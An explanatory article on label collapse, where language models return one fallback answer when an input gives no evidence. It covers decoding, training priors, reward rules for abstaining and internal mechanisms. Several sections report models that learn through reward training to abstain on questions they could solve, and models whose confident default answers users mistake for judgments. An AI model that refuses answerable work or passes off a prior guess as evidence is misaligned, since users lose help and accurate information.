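# What language models answer when the input gives no evidence: majority-label collapse and yes/no bias

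## How a missing clue turns into one repeated answer

Language models often have to choose from a short list of permitted answers, or labels, such as "yes" and "no" or the letters A to D. When the input contains no evidence about the answer, many models return one label almost every time instead of varying their choices. That label is the model's fallback answer, and the pattern is called label collapse. A model can get respectable benchmark scores despite label collapse. A user who asks about a document can also mistake the fallback for something the model found in the text.

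Suppose someone asks a model twenty yes/no questions about a lease, such as whether the tenant may sublet or whether the landlord pays for repairs, but forgets to attach the lease. The model answers "no" to all twenty, and each answer reads as if the model had checked the lease.

Something similar happens with images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked several models 1,852 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat or the same square of random noise. Three of the models use the image when it is a real X-ray, but when given the cat or the noise, they said "no" to every question they answered. One of them, Gemma-4-26B, refused to answer most of the questions when shown the cat, usually with the sentence "I cannot answer this question because there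 is no chest". A fourth model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" whatever the image was, so the repeated answer is not always "no".

### Tokens, training and decoding

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, based on the tokens so far. Two stages of training set these probabilities. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers on a very large body of text so that the token that came next in the text gets more probability. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, more specialised set, typically instructions with good responses, or with rewards for good responses.

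A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes sampling favor the most probable tokens more strongly, and near zero it amounts to greedy decoding (*A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023). Text generators rarely decode greedily in practice, according to *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), partly because the result is repetitive. Researchers who score yes/no answers often take the most probable label because it gives one repeatable answer per question.

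### What remains without evidence

Let x be the part of the input that could settle the question: the lease, the X-ray. Bayes' rule gives the probability of "yes" after x as P(yes) × P(x | yes) / P(x), and likewise for "no". Dividing one by the other cancels P(x), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(yes | x) / P(no | x)] = log [P(yes) / P(no)] + log [P(x | yes) / P(x | no)]

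The left side is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". A positive value favours "yes", a negative value favours "no", and zero means no preference. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which is the preference before x is taken into account. The second is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of x if "yes" is correct divided by its probability if "no" is correct. A lease clause that is four times as probable under "yes" as under "no" adds log 4, about 1.39 (natural logarithms throughout). If x is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only the prior remains.

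This is an identity about probabilities and does not describe what the network computes. The model gives us only the left side. To find the prior, researchers give the model an input with no content and measure the left side for that input. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) describes a method that averages over "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. The result is the label prior, which depends slightly on the choice of content-free inputs.

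The question also stays in the prompt, and its wording can bias the answer. In the X-ray study, a medical model that received only the question text answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. With the image left out, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of them, so it strongly favored "no" but didn't always choose it. A model gives the same answer every time only if its prior favors that answer on every question.

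"Yes", "yes" and the same words with a leading space are different tokens, so *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the "yes" variants, and separately those of all the "no" variants, before taking the logarithms. The log-odds can also be calculated from the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) subtract one label word's score from the other's, which cancels the normalising constant.

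### From a slight preference to "no" every time

Accounts of label collapse often conflate three steps, each of which can happen without the others. The model's probabilities return to the prior, a forced choice rescales them, and greedy decoding picks the answer with the larger probability.

Suppose a model is asked a yes/no question about a lease that is missing from its input. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.03 and "no" 0.06, and the other 0.91 is spread over all other first words, such as "It", "The", "I" and "Please". The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are log (0.03/0.06), or −0.69, a mild preference for "no". This preference is the model's prior, which it falls back on without the lease. Whether a real network does this is an empirical question, and the reasons why training pushes it that way come later. The preference doesn't yet produce a repeated "no", because a model that can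 write any answer would probably begin with one of the other words and might well ask for the lease.

A forced choice removes that way out. It is an instruction or a scoring rule that admits only the listed labels, and the scoring version divides each label's probability by their sum. Here 0.03/0.09 gives 1/3 for "yes" and 0.06/0.09 gives 2/3 for "no". The log-odds have not moved: they are still −0.69, and *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) shows that two-way probabilities and log-odds carry exactly the same information, since P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^−δ) where δ is the log-odds. What has gone is the 0.91. Anyone who sees only the rescaled numbers reads 67% for "no" where the model gave it 6%. (An instruction to answer "yes" or "no" also changes the input, so it may shift the log-odds too.)

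Rescaling can help when the model has evidence to work with. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked models to name a secret word from the internal activity of another model, which did contain evidence of the word. Scoring a list of 20 candidate words beat free text on every model, in one case by more than a factor of two, because generic words such as "secret" had drawn probability away from the right word in free text. But this procedure always returns one of the 20 words, even when there is no evidence for any of them.

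Some models decline to answer when the rules allow it, but they do so inconsistently. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests models on questions about several views of one scene, includes a condition without images. Three models never declined a question in that condition. A fourth, Gemma-4-31B, declined 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

Suppose the invented model now gives "yes" a probability of 1/3 and "no" a probability of 2/3 on each of 300 questions. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable answer, so it returns "no" all 300 times, whereas sampling would return about 200 "no" and 100 "yes". Greedy decoding would also return 300 "no" answers if the probabilities were 0.51 for "no" and 0.49 for "yes". Getting "no" every time therefore shows the sign of the log-odds but almost nothing about their size.

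Greedy decoding hides weak evidence in the same way. If the prior favors "no" by two to one, evidence for "yes" needs a likelihood ratio above 2 to change the answer. A clause with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises P(yes) from 0.33 to 0.43, so the answer is still "no".

Asking again adds no information, because greedy decoding gives the same text for the same prompt. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* notes that restarting greedy decoding from any point in a model's reasoning reproduces the same ending, which the paper calls "a tautology of deterministic decoding". A run of identical answers is more informative under sampling. If a model favored "no" two to one, twenty in a row would come up about three times in ten thousand, so a sampled run of that length points to a much stronger preference.

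### Four situations with the same answer sheet

The same column of "no" can come from inputs that differ in what they offer the model.

The input may be empty or contain only a placeholder such as "N/A". Researchers use such inputs on purpose to measure the model's label prior.

In other cases the missing piece is a fact. The question is well formed, but the answer is neither in the input nor among the things the model learned in training, so whether an input counts as a no-evidence input depends on the model as well as the text. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, using questions that look just like the fine-tuning questions but need concepts that pretraining did not supply. Removing the passage from a reading-comprehension question does not guarantee that the model lacks the answer. In *Your Benchmark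 Is Not Saturated* (2026), removing the passages from the RACE reading-comprehension test lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only 43% of its original value. Results on yes/no questions are harder to interpret. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four OLMo models got between 36% and 61% of the BoolQ questions right without the passages. Scores in that range could come from patchy knowledge, guessing or one constant answer, and accuracy alone cannot separate them.

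In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) tested Laya, a small classifier that picks an option without writing any text, on documents made entirely of office boilerplate such as room bookings and badge rules. A single option accounted for 71% to 98% of its answers, depending on the question. But an irrelevant input can produce different answers from a missing one. In the X-ray study, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" 30.5% of the time without an image and never when shown the cat. Perhaps the model recognised that the picture was not an X-ray and answered "no" for that reason. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that their test cannot distinguish a system that finds no evidence from one that recognises the wrong kind of picture.

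Finally, the input may contain evidence that the model fails to use. Guo and Yuan gave models eight worked examples, four per label, followed by a sentence to classify. With "yes" and "no" as the label words, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base answered "yes" to all 200 sentences. With "strong" and "weak", the same models split their answers roughly evenly and classified well, so they could handle both the format and the task. In the formula, the model's likelihood ratio is too close to 1 to outweigh its preference for "yes", although a competent reader's would be far from 1 on each sentence.

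This last situation needs a different fix, because supplying the document helps only when the model doesn't already have it. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) found both failures on vague financial queries. Models substituted a default for a missing fact, and models that had fetched the fact did not always use it.

### Why the constant answer can be a good guess

Suppose the correct answer is "no" for two thirds of the questions, and nothing in the input shows which ones. Always answering "no" gets 67% right. Answering "no" at random two thirds of the time and "yes" otherwise gets 4/9 + 1/9, or 56%. If the scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, always answering "no" is the best policy. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that picking the most probable option is the best rule under all-or-nothing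 scoring, and that it over-represents that option.

Whether guessing is worthwhile depends on how abstaining is scored. Kang and colleagues gave models +2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess on a four-option question would score −1.75 on average. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when it scored 0. A blind guess is more likely to be right on a yes/no question. Even when abstaining scores 0, repeating "no" scores higher on average if "no" is correct more than 60% of the time. This assumes that the model's fallback is the more common answer, which it may not be.

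The guess becomes a problem when someone mistakes it for a judgment. A "no" from the prior looks the same as a "no" based on the lease, and the model's confidence may be the same too. Laya's average probability for its chosen option was 0.57 whether the decisive passage was in its input or had been cut off.

Correct answers are also poor evidence that a model had a clue to work from. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a test in which five models answered image questions without the images. At least one model was right on 86% of the yes/no questions. With five independent coin flips per question, at least one would be right on about 97%, so the 86% figure is not evidence that the questions gave away their answers.

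A model that always gives the same answer can appear to have expert skill if most labels in the test set match that answer. Lotfinia and colleagues had three radiologists read 80 X-rays chosen to span a range of difficulty, all of which showed the finding in question. The radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes".

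## How training sets the fallback answer

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (fine-tuning on written example answers) use the same loss, called cross-entropy. For each example it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer in the data, so a confident mistake costs a lot. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes/no questions, 700 of which have the answer "no", and it finds nothing in the questions that separates the two groups. The best it can do is give "no" the same probability q on every question. Its average loss is then

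L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.611. The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. As q approaches 1, the loss grows without limit because each of the 300 "yes" examples adds more and more to it.

With any number of labels, the average loss of a constant prediction q is H(p) + KL(p‖q), where p is the label distribution of the training set. The entropy H(p) does not depend on q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best constant prediction is therefore the label distribution of the training set.

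If 70% of the training answers are "no", training gives the model only a prior toward "no". When the input gives no evidence, cross-entropy loss is lowest if the model assigns "no" a probability of 70%, and it penalizes certainty. The log-odds of "no" against "yes" are then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model answers "no" every time only under greedy decoding, which always picks the more probable answer.

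Networks pass through this solution early in training. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) worked with squared error, for which the best constant is the average output. They proved that a simple class of linear networks learns this constant first, and they saw the same thing in image classifiers, whose outputs at first hardly differed between inputs. Language models have a similar phase. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. For facts such as a person's university, the models soon learned which answers were common but not which answer went with which person, so the loss fell to the entropy of the overall distribution and stayed there for a while. This plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn.

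Once the models had learned facts about the people in their training data, they gave overconfident wrong answers about people they had never seen, though with less confidence than for familiar people. If they had gone back to predicting the overall distribution, their loss would have matched that of the early plateau. So a model that has learned a constant prediction does not necessarily return to it when it is asked about something it doesn't know.

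### Blind guesses on unfamiliar examples

Kang and colleagues have a hypothesis about what teaches a model its fallback. When fine-tuning starts, the pretrained model already knows enough to answer some of the examples. On the others it has little to build on, but it can still lower the loss by learning what kind of answer such examples usually have. They call this a "blind guess" and define it as

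P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

where sᵢ is the training signal for example i, L is the loss, and P is one distribution over answers that ignores the question. With cross-entropy, the derivation above applies to the unfamiliar examples alone, so P_unf is their label distribution. Kang and colleagues also expect the fine-tuned model to fall back on P_unf when it later meets an unfamiliar question.

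This can reverse the predicted answer. If the pretrained model can work out 800 of the same 1,000 questions, 650 with the answer "no" and 150 with "yes", the other 200 are 50 "no" and 150 "yes". "No" is still the majority label of the fine-tuning set, but the blind guess is 75% "yes".

To test the hypothesis, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with answers A to D. They first measured how unfamiliar each question was by showing the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct letter. They counted a question as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, which means a probability below about 70%. This cut-off is generous because it can include questions for which the model already gave the correct letter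 the highest probability.

Half of the fine-tuning examples were familiar and half were unfamiliar. In one version, the target answers were spread evenly over A to D in both halves. In the other, the familiar half stayed even, but the targets in the unfamiliar half were split evenly between B and C. Both fine-tuned models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards 25% for each letter and the second towards 50% B and 50% C.

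Across the second data set, B and C were each the target 37.5% of the time, and A and D 12.5% each. A model falling back on the label distribution of all its fine-tuning data would have kept 12.5% of its probability on A and 12.5% on D. The drift towards B and C alone fits the label distribution of the unfamiliar half much better. Kang and colleagues also plotted the test questions separately by correct letter, so the drift can't be explained by B and C happening to be right.

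They ran a similar test on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short free-text answers. The pretrained model answered each question 12 times, and a question counted as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. One model was trained on the true answers to all questions, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model was trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, and it increasingly gave that answer instead.

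Kang and colleagues trained a third model as a control, using "I don't know" labels just as often as for the second but putting them on randomly chosen examples. Its answers did not vary with unfamiliarity. The number of "I don't know" labels therefore can't explain the second model's behaviour, which depended on which examples had them. The published version of the study repeats the TriviaQA experiments on another open model, Mistral 7B, with similar results.

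In the experiment closest to a yes/no question, Kang and colleagues trained two reward models, which score other models' answers during training, to predict whether an answer was correct (1) or incorrect (0). Half of the familiar examples were correct, while the unfamiliar examples were all correct for one model and all incorrect for the other. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's predictions drifted towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the answer was correct. Kang and colleagues then trained a reward model whose unfamiliar examples had mostly low scores. When they used it to train a model to write film and book plots, 80% of the facts in the plots were true, compared with 54% under a standard reward model.

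These results don't show that unfamiliar fine-tuning examples are why a general-purpose chat model says "no" to everything. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are small, old models, and each test used a model fine-tuned for a single task, with test questions from the same source. Those models lacked knowledge, whereas the model in the lease example lacks a document. The MMLU models also drifted towards a distribution of answers, not a single letter. At exactly 50% B and 50% C, neither letter is a fallback, and greedy decoding would pick whichever the model made slightly more probable. Kang and colleagues leave open what happens with questions a model half knows, which are probably the most common kind.

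### What newer models add

Later studies have mostly examined a related question, how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects what a model already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that wrong answers increase linearly as a model learns the new facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned on 8,000 facts the model knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known. Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed stable.

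One explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows, because every training example has an answer. If so, training on any unknown fact should have this effect. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented facts about places with city-like names such as "Bergadena", or about places with code names such as "Loc_fcfb42". The city-like names damaged the models' knowledge of real places, and did more damage as their number grew. The code names did almost no damage, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference between similar stored facts is a main cause.

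That result is limited evidence against the blind-guess hypothesis, because the errors in this study are wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, while the hypothesis is about questions it could never answer. A model might also learn to answer confidently about code names without doing the same for cities, because the two are easy to tell apart. Still, the study is a reason not to attribute every confident error after fine-tuning to copied behaviour.

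Training methods that teach models to say "I don't know" already rely on how labels are assigned. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) explains that R-Tuning sorts training questions into known and unknown and attaches expressions of uncertainty to the unknown ones, while IDK-Tuning shifts probability to a special refusal token. The paper's own method weights examples by how well the model knows them, which improved the expression of uncertainty on unknown questions, with accuracy comparable to ordinary fine-tuning.

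### How reward rules decide between guessing and abstaining

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer and receives a score for it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. If each correct answer earns one point and 70% of the correct answers are "no", a model with no evidence from the input scores best by always answering "no". Cross-entropy training would instead lead it to give "no" a probability of 70%. Reward training can therefore produce a constant answer even without greedy decoding, although developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which weakens the effect.

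In the reward experiments described earlier, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and either −3 or 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right scores 5p − 3 on average. A blind guess among four letters therefore averages −1.75, which is better than abstaining if abstaining scores −3 but worse if it scores 0. When abstaining scores −3, guessing is better if it has any chance of being right. The models guessed under this rule even on TriviaQA, where a blind guess is almost never right and the advantage is tiny. At the start of reinforcement learning they abstained half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA, so training with the −3 score for abstaining reduced a behaviour they already had.

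Most later work uses a simpler scale of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which put the threshold at 50% and 99%. Kang's rule with 0 for abstaining is the case λ = 1.5. At λ = 0, a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining, so the model should always answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks and training procedures favor guessing in this way.

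Turning the formula round gives the penalty at which abstaining overtakes a blind guess, λ = p/(1 − p):

| Blind guess | Chance of being right | Abstaining is better if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| One of four equally frequent letters | 25% | 0.33 |
| "Yes" or "no", equally frequent | 50% | 1 |
| Always "no", where "no" is right two times in three | 67% | 2 |
| Always "no", where "no" is right nine times in ten | 90% | 9 |

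Yes/no questions therefore need much harsher penalties for wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do. *TIAR* (2026) derives a fixed threshold for a widely used rule that scores +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. This discourages a blind guess among four options, but when yes/no answers are uneven, always giving the majority answer still scores higher on average than "I don't know". *TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success on each question, from +1 when all its attempts fail to −1 when all succeed.

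### When abstaining becomes the constant answer

The arithmetic describes how an ideal learner would answer each question separately. But a network shares its parameters across questions, so training can push all its answers in one direction.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed how this affects abstaining. If the model would lose points on average by answering everything, training makes it more likely to abstain. Part of that change applies to all questions, so the model also becomes more likely to abstain where answering would gain points on average. They prove that a learner with a separate parameter for each question would avoid this and settle close to the right threshold. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model gives little protection, because it weakens as the probability of answering approaches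 zero. In experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took fewer than ten training updates to stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model later recovered.

The way training compares answers can also change how confident a model must be before it answers. Many methods sample a group of answers to the same question and rescale their scores by how much the scores vary. Che and colleagues show that when nearly all the sampled answers are abstentions, this rescaling removes the effect of the size of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, so any λ behaves like 1. Setting λ = 4.5 is meant to require 82% confidence, but in this case the model learns to answer at anything above 50%.

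Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, also found a similar failure on school mathematics problems. They started from a small Qwen model that got 70% of the problems right when it answered. The predicted tipping point was therefore a penalty of λ = 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of roughly 3, but at roughly 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of the test problems. At that penalty, an ideal learner would still answer every problem on which it was right more than nine times in ten, and a model that averages 70% presumably has many such problems.

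*KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and traces it to early training, when many groups of sampled answers contain only mistakes and abstentions. Abstentions score higher than mistakes, so training makes them more common. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, they all score the same, and the model has no difference to learn from.

This problem is avoidable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Che and colleagues remove abstaining from training. Their model always answers and reports its confidence, and a threshold applied afterwards determines whether the user sees the answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also tested a separate component that selects which answers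 to release. On TriviaQA, it released more answers than a simpler confidence filter, with fewer errors among them, but the paper does not claim that abstention is reliable across data sets.

### A constant verdict from balanced data

Rewards can also bias a model toward "yes" or "no" when the two are correct equally often. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a Python function was correct, and half of the functions were. The verdict "correct" always earned a reward b, because nothing checked it. The verdict "buggy" earned a larger reward r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. If the model finds such an input for a buggy function with probability p, "buggy" earns pr on average. When pr was 5% below b, both models ended up answering "correct" for nearly every buggy function.

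In one run, they also pushed the verdict the other way by raising r so that "buggy" received 25% more reward on average and training a model on buggy functions alone. After 30 updates, the model called none of the correct functions correct, compared with 80% before. On a related task with logic puzzles, they measured how far an update on one puzzle moved the verdict on others. Before reinforcement learning, an update moved the verdict almost equally on puzzles with opposite answers, "as if it shifted one bias shared by both classes".

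## What happens inside the network

If training can shift a model's answers to opposite puzzles in the same direction, something in the network must push every answer that way. Researchers have proposed that this push could come from constants that determine the output when the signal from an unusual input fades, neurons that adjust the output for how common each word is, or attention to the word "No" in the instruction.

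Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers, or vector, that every layer adds to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons then process the vector at each position. A matrix turns the last token's final vector into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The log-odds between two labels are the difference between their logits, so anything the layers add regardless of the question shifts every answer towards the same label.

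### When the input signal fades

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) hypothesise in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a classifier's predictions move towards the best constant prediction as inputs become less like its training data. For cross-entropy loss, the best constant prediction is the label distribution of the training set.

One layer of a network, together with everything after it, has the form

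f(x) = g(σ(Wφ(x) + b))

Here φ(x) is the vector that reaches the layer from input x, W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a set of learned constants called biases, σ is a simple nonlinear function and g stands for the remaining layers. After training, W responds mainly to the few directions along which the vectors from training inputs lie. The vector from an unusual input points partly in other directions, so Wφ(x) is smaller, and the shrinkage builds up over the layers. If Wφ(x) reached zero, the output would be g(σ(b)), which is the same for every input.

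Suppose a classifier's constants contribute 0.85 towards "no", and a typical "yes" input contributes 4 towards "yes". The classifier answers "yes" by a margin of 3.15. If an unusual "yes" input loses half its signal in each of three layers, only 0.5 is left, and the classifier answers "no" by a margin of 0.35.

To test the hypothesis, Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They compared the usual inputs with noisy, blurred or redrawn pictures, or with pictures and reviews from new sources. They used a separate classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs, and measured unusualness by its average confidence, from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1. They trained the main models with three losses: cross-entropy, squared error and a Gaussian loss, for which the model predicts a mean and a spread. They measured distance from the best constant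 by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, or by the squared difference for squared error. Under all three losses, this distance generally fell as the inputs became more unusual.

On strange inputs, the Gaussian models' predicted spread grew, as the best constant prediction would require. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, Kang and colleagues found that the product of a layer's weights and its input, Wφ(x), shrank in the later layers as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. When they calculated the network's output with this product set to zero at a late layer, the result was close to the constant output that minimizes training loss. They found the same pattern in a larger image network.

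This evidence is mostly correlational. The zero-signal calculation shows what the constants would do alone, but the experiments didn't test whether shrinking an ordinary input's signal changes the model's answer. In the clearest intervention, Kang and colleagues changed the training targets. They trained image models to predict a reward of +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a model that falls back on it should abstain. These models did abstain more often as the images became stranger, whereas ordinary classifiers almost never did.

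In a mathematical analysis of simplified networks, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the label distribution of the whole training set only if those examples have the same balance of labels. For example, if 70% of all examples are "no" but the examples at the boundary are evenly split, the bias is zero. A subset of the training data can also determine a model's blind guesses on unfamiliar examples.

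Some unusual inputs have the opposite effect. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool a classifier, the signal grew and the predictions moved away from the best constant. A model that estimates age from photographs of faces fell back on the constant when the pictures were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. The researchers guess that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

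The evidence for text is thin. The only text model was DistilBERT, a small classifier, and Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that it misclassified. Wrong predictions tend to be less confident than right ones, so this selection alone could bring the average closer to the best constant.

Applying the result to a chat model requires further assumptions. A question about a lease that nobody attached is ordinary English, so there may be no unusual signal to fade. The constants may also differ. Llama models, for instance, have no bias terms, so anything constant in their answers has to come from text that all the prompts share, such as the instruction. A faded signal is only one possible reason the X-ray models said "no" to every question about a cat.

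### Neurons that adjust for word frequency

For a model in pretraining, the best constant prediction is the frequency distribution of all tokens in the training text, not just "yes" and "no". Words such as "the" are near the top. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a network has parts that move its output towards or away from this distribution.

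They started with Pythia 410M, a small open model whose training text is public, and counted how often each token occurred in that text. The less certain the model was about the next token, the closer its output tended to be to these frequencies. This is a correlation, so they then looked for neurons that might produce it.

Each neuron in the last layer has an activation, which depends on the text so far, and adds a fixed pattern multiplied by that activation. The relevant pattern gives token i the value

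vᵢ = log pᵢ − average of log p over the vocabulary

where pᵢ is the token's frequency. Adding c times this pattern to the logits multiplies each token's probability by pᵢ^c, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The log-odds of "no" against "yes" therefore change by c × log(p_no/p_yes). If "no" were twice as common as "yes" in the training text, c = 0.5 would add 0.35 towards "no", and c = −0.5 would add 0.35 towards "yes".

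To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling a part and observing what changes. They fixed one neuron at its average activation while the model read web text, and measured the average absolute change in loss. Then they repeated the calculation but restored the part of the logits that lies along the frequency pattern. If restoring it removes most of the change, the neuron works mainly through token frequency. The share of its effect that runs through frequency is

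1 − (change with the frequency part restored) / (total change)

In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, this share was about 0.6 for a group of neurons in the last layer. Ablating such neurons in the two Pythia models substantially changed the distance between the output and the token frequencies. In GPT-2 Small, other neurons had a much larger effect on that distance.

These ablations are direct causal evidence that the neurons alter the output distribution, but their effect on a particular pair of labels is harder to predict. When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M becomes more active, it lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the output closer to the token frequencies in the training data, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. If "no" is the more common label, a neuron like this would push the answer towards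 "yes", even while moving the overall output towards the training frequencies.

The effect also depends on the text. Stolfo and colleagues gave Pythia 410M passages in which the same 100 tokens appeared twice, and four of the six frequency neurons they tracked became more active during the repetition. Holding three of them, including neuron 417, at their average activity made the model less certain. On ordinary text, neuron 417 made the model less certain when it was active, so its effect was reversed on the repeated text.

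The same study describes entropy neurons, which change the model's certainty differently. They add to the vector in directions that the final matrix maps to almost zero. This makes the vector longer, and a normalisation step just before the matrix divides by that length, so all the logits shrink together and log-odds of −0.69 might become −0.35. In GPT-2 Small, holding one entropy neuron at its average value during repeated text reduced entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by up to 70%. Scaling of this kind has little effect on which token ranks first, so it can make a preference for "no" look weak or strong but cannot explain why the preference exists.

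None of this work involved yes/no questions. Stolfo and colleagues leave question answering for future research, and the frequency neurons they describe are in models with at most about a billion parameters. It is an open question whether these neurons contribute to a chat model's fallback answer.

### Attention to the word "No"

Yes/no prompts often contain both permitted answers, as in "You MUST answer Yes or No". *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a bias towards "no" arises because some attention heads attend more to the "No" in this instruction than to the "Yes".

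At each position in the text, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. The larger a token's weight, the more of its information the head copies. For one head and one prompt, the negative attention score is

NAS = Σᵢ (Aᵢ,Yes + Aᵢ,No) × log(Aᵢ,No / Aᵢ,Yes)

where Aᵢ,Yes and Aᵢ,No are the weights that position i gives to the two words, and the sum runs from the end of the instruction to the end of the prompt. The first factor measures how much the head attends to the two answers at all. The logarithm is positive if "No" gets more weight and negative if "Yes" does. A position with weights of 0.3 on "No" and 0.1 on "Yes" adds 0.4 × log 3, or 0.44. With weights of 0.003 and 0.001, the ratio is the same but the position adds only 0.0044. Adding up the scores of all heads gives a total for the model.

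Yu and colleagues tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Across 1,500 questions, the total score correlated with the model's confidence in "no", with coefficients from 0.36 for Mistral to 0.63 for Gemma. When they controlled for confidence in "yes", the relationship remained statistically significant for every model except Llama 3. They also listed the 100 highest-scoring heads for questions on each of three subjects, general knowledge, mathematics and logic. The lists overlapped by 74% to 80%, so much of the pattern does not depend on the subject.

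The causation behind this correlation could run in either direction, since a head might attend to "No" because earlier layers had already favored that answer. Word order is another possible explanation. In the three instructions that Yu and colleagues print, "No" always comes after "Yes", so a head that attends more to the last option would get a positive score even if it had nothing to do with negation. Reversing the order would show whether the head responds to "No" itself or to its position.

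To change the heads, Yu and colleagues collected questions that a model could answer in its own words, asked it to confirm the correct answer ("Is the answer …?"), and kept the cases where it wrongly said "no". They trained up to 30 high-scoring heads on these cases, one at a time, with "yes" as the target, changing only the weights that determine where a head attends. To limit overcorrection, they undid any update that raised the score and stopped once the score fell below the lowest value seen on questions where the model had correctly said "yes".

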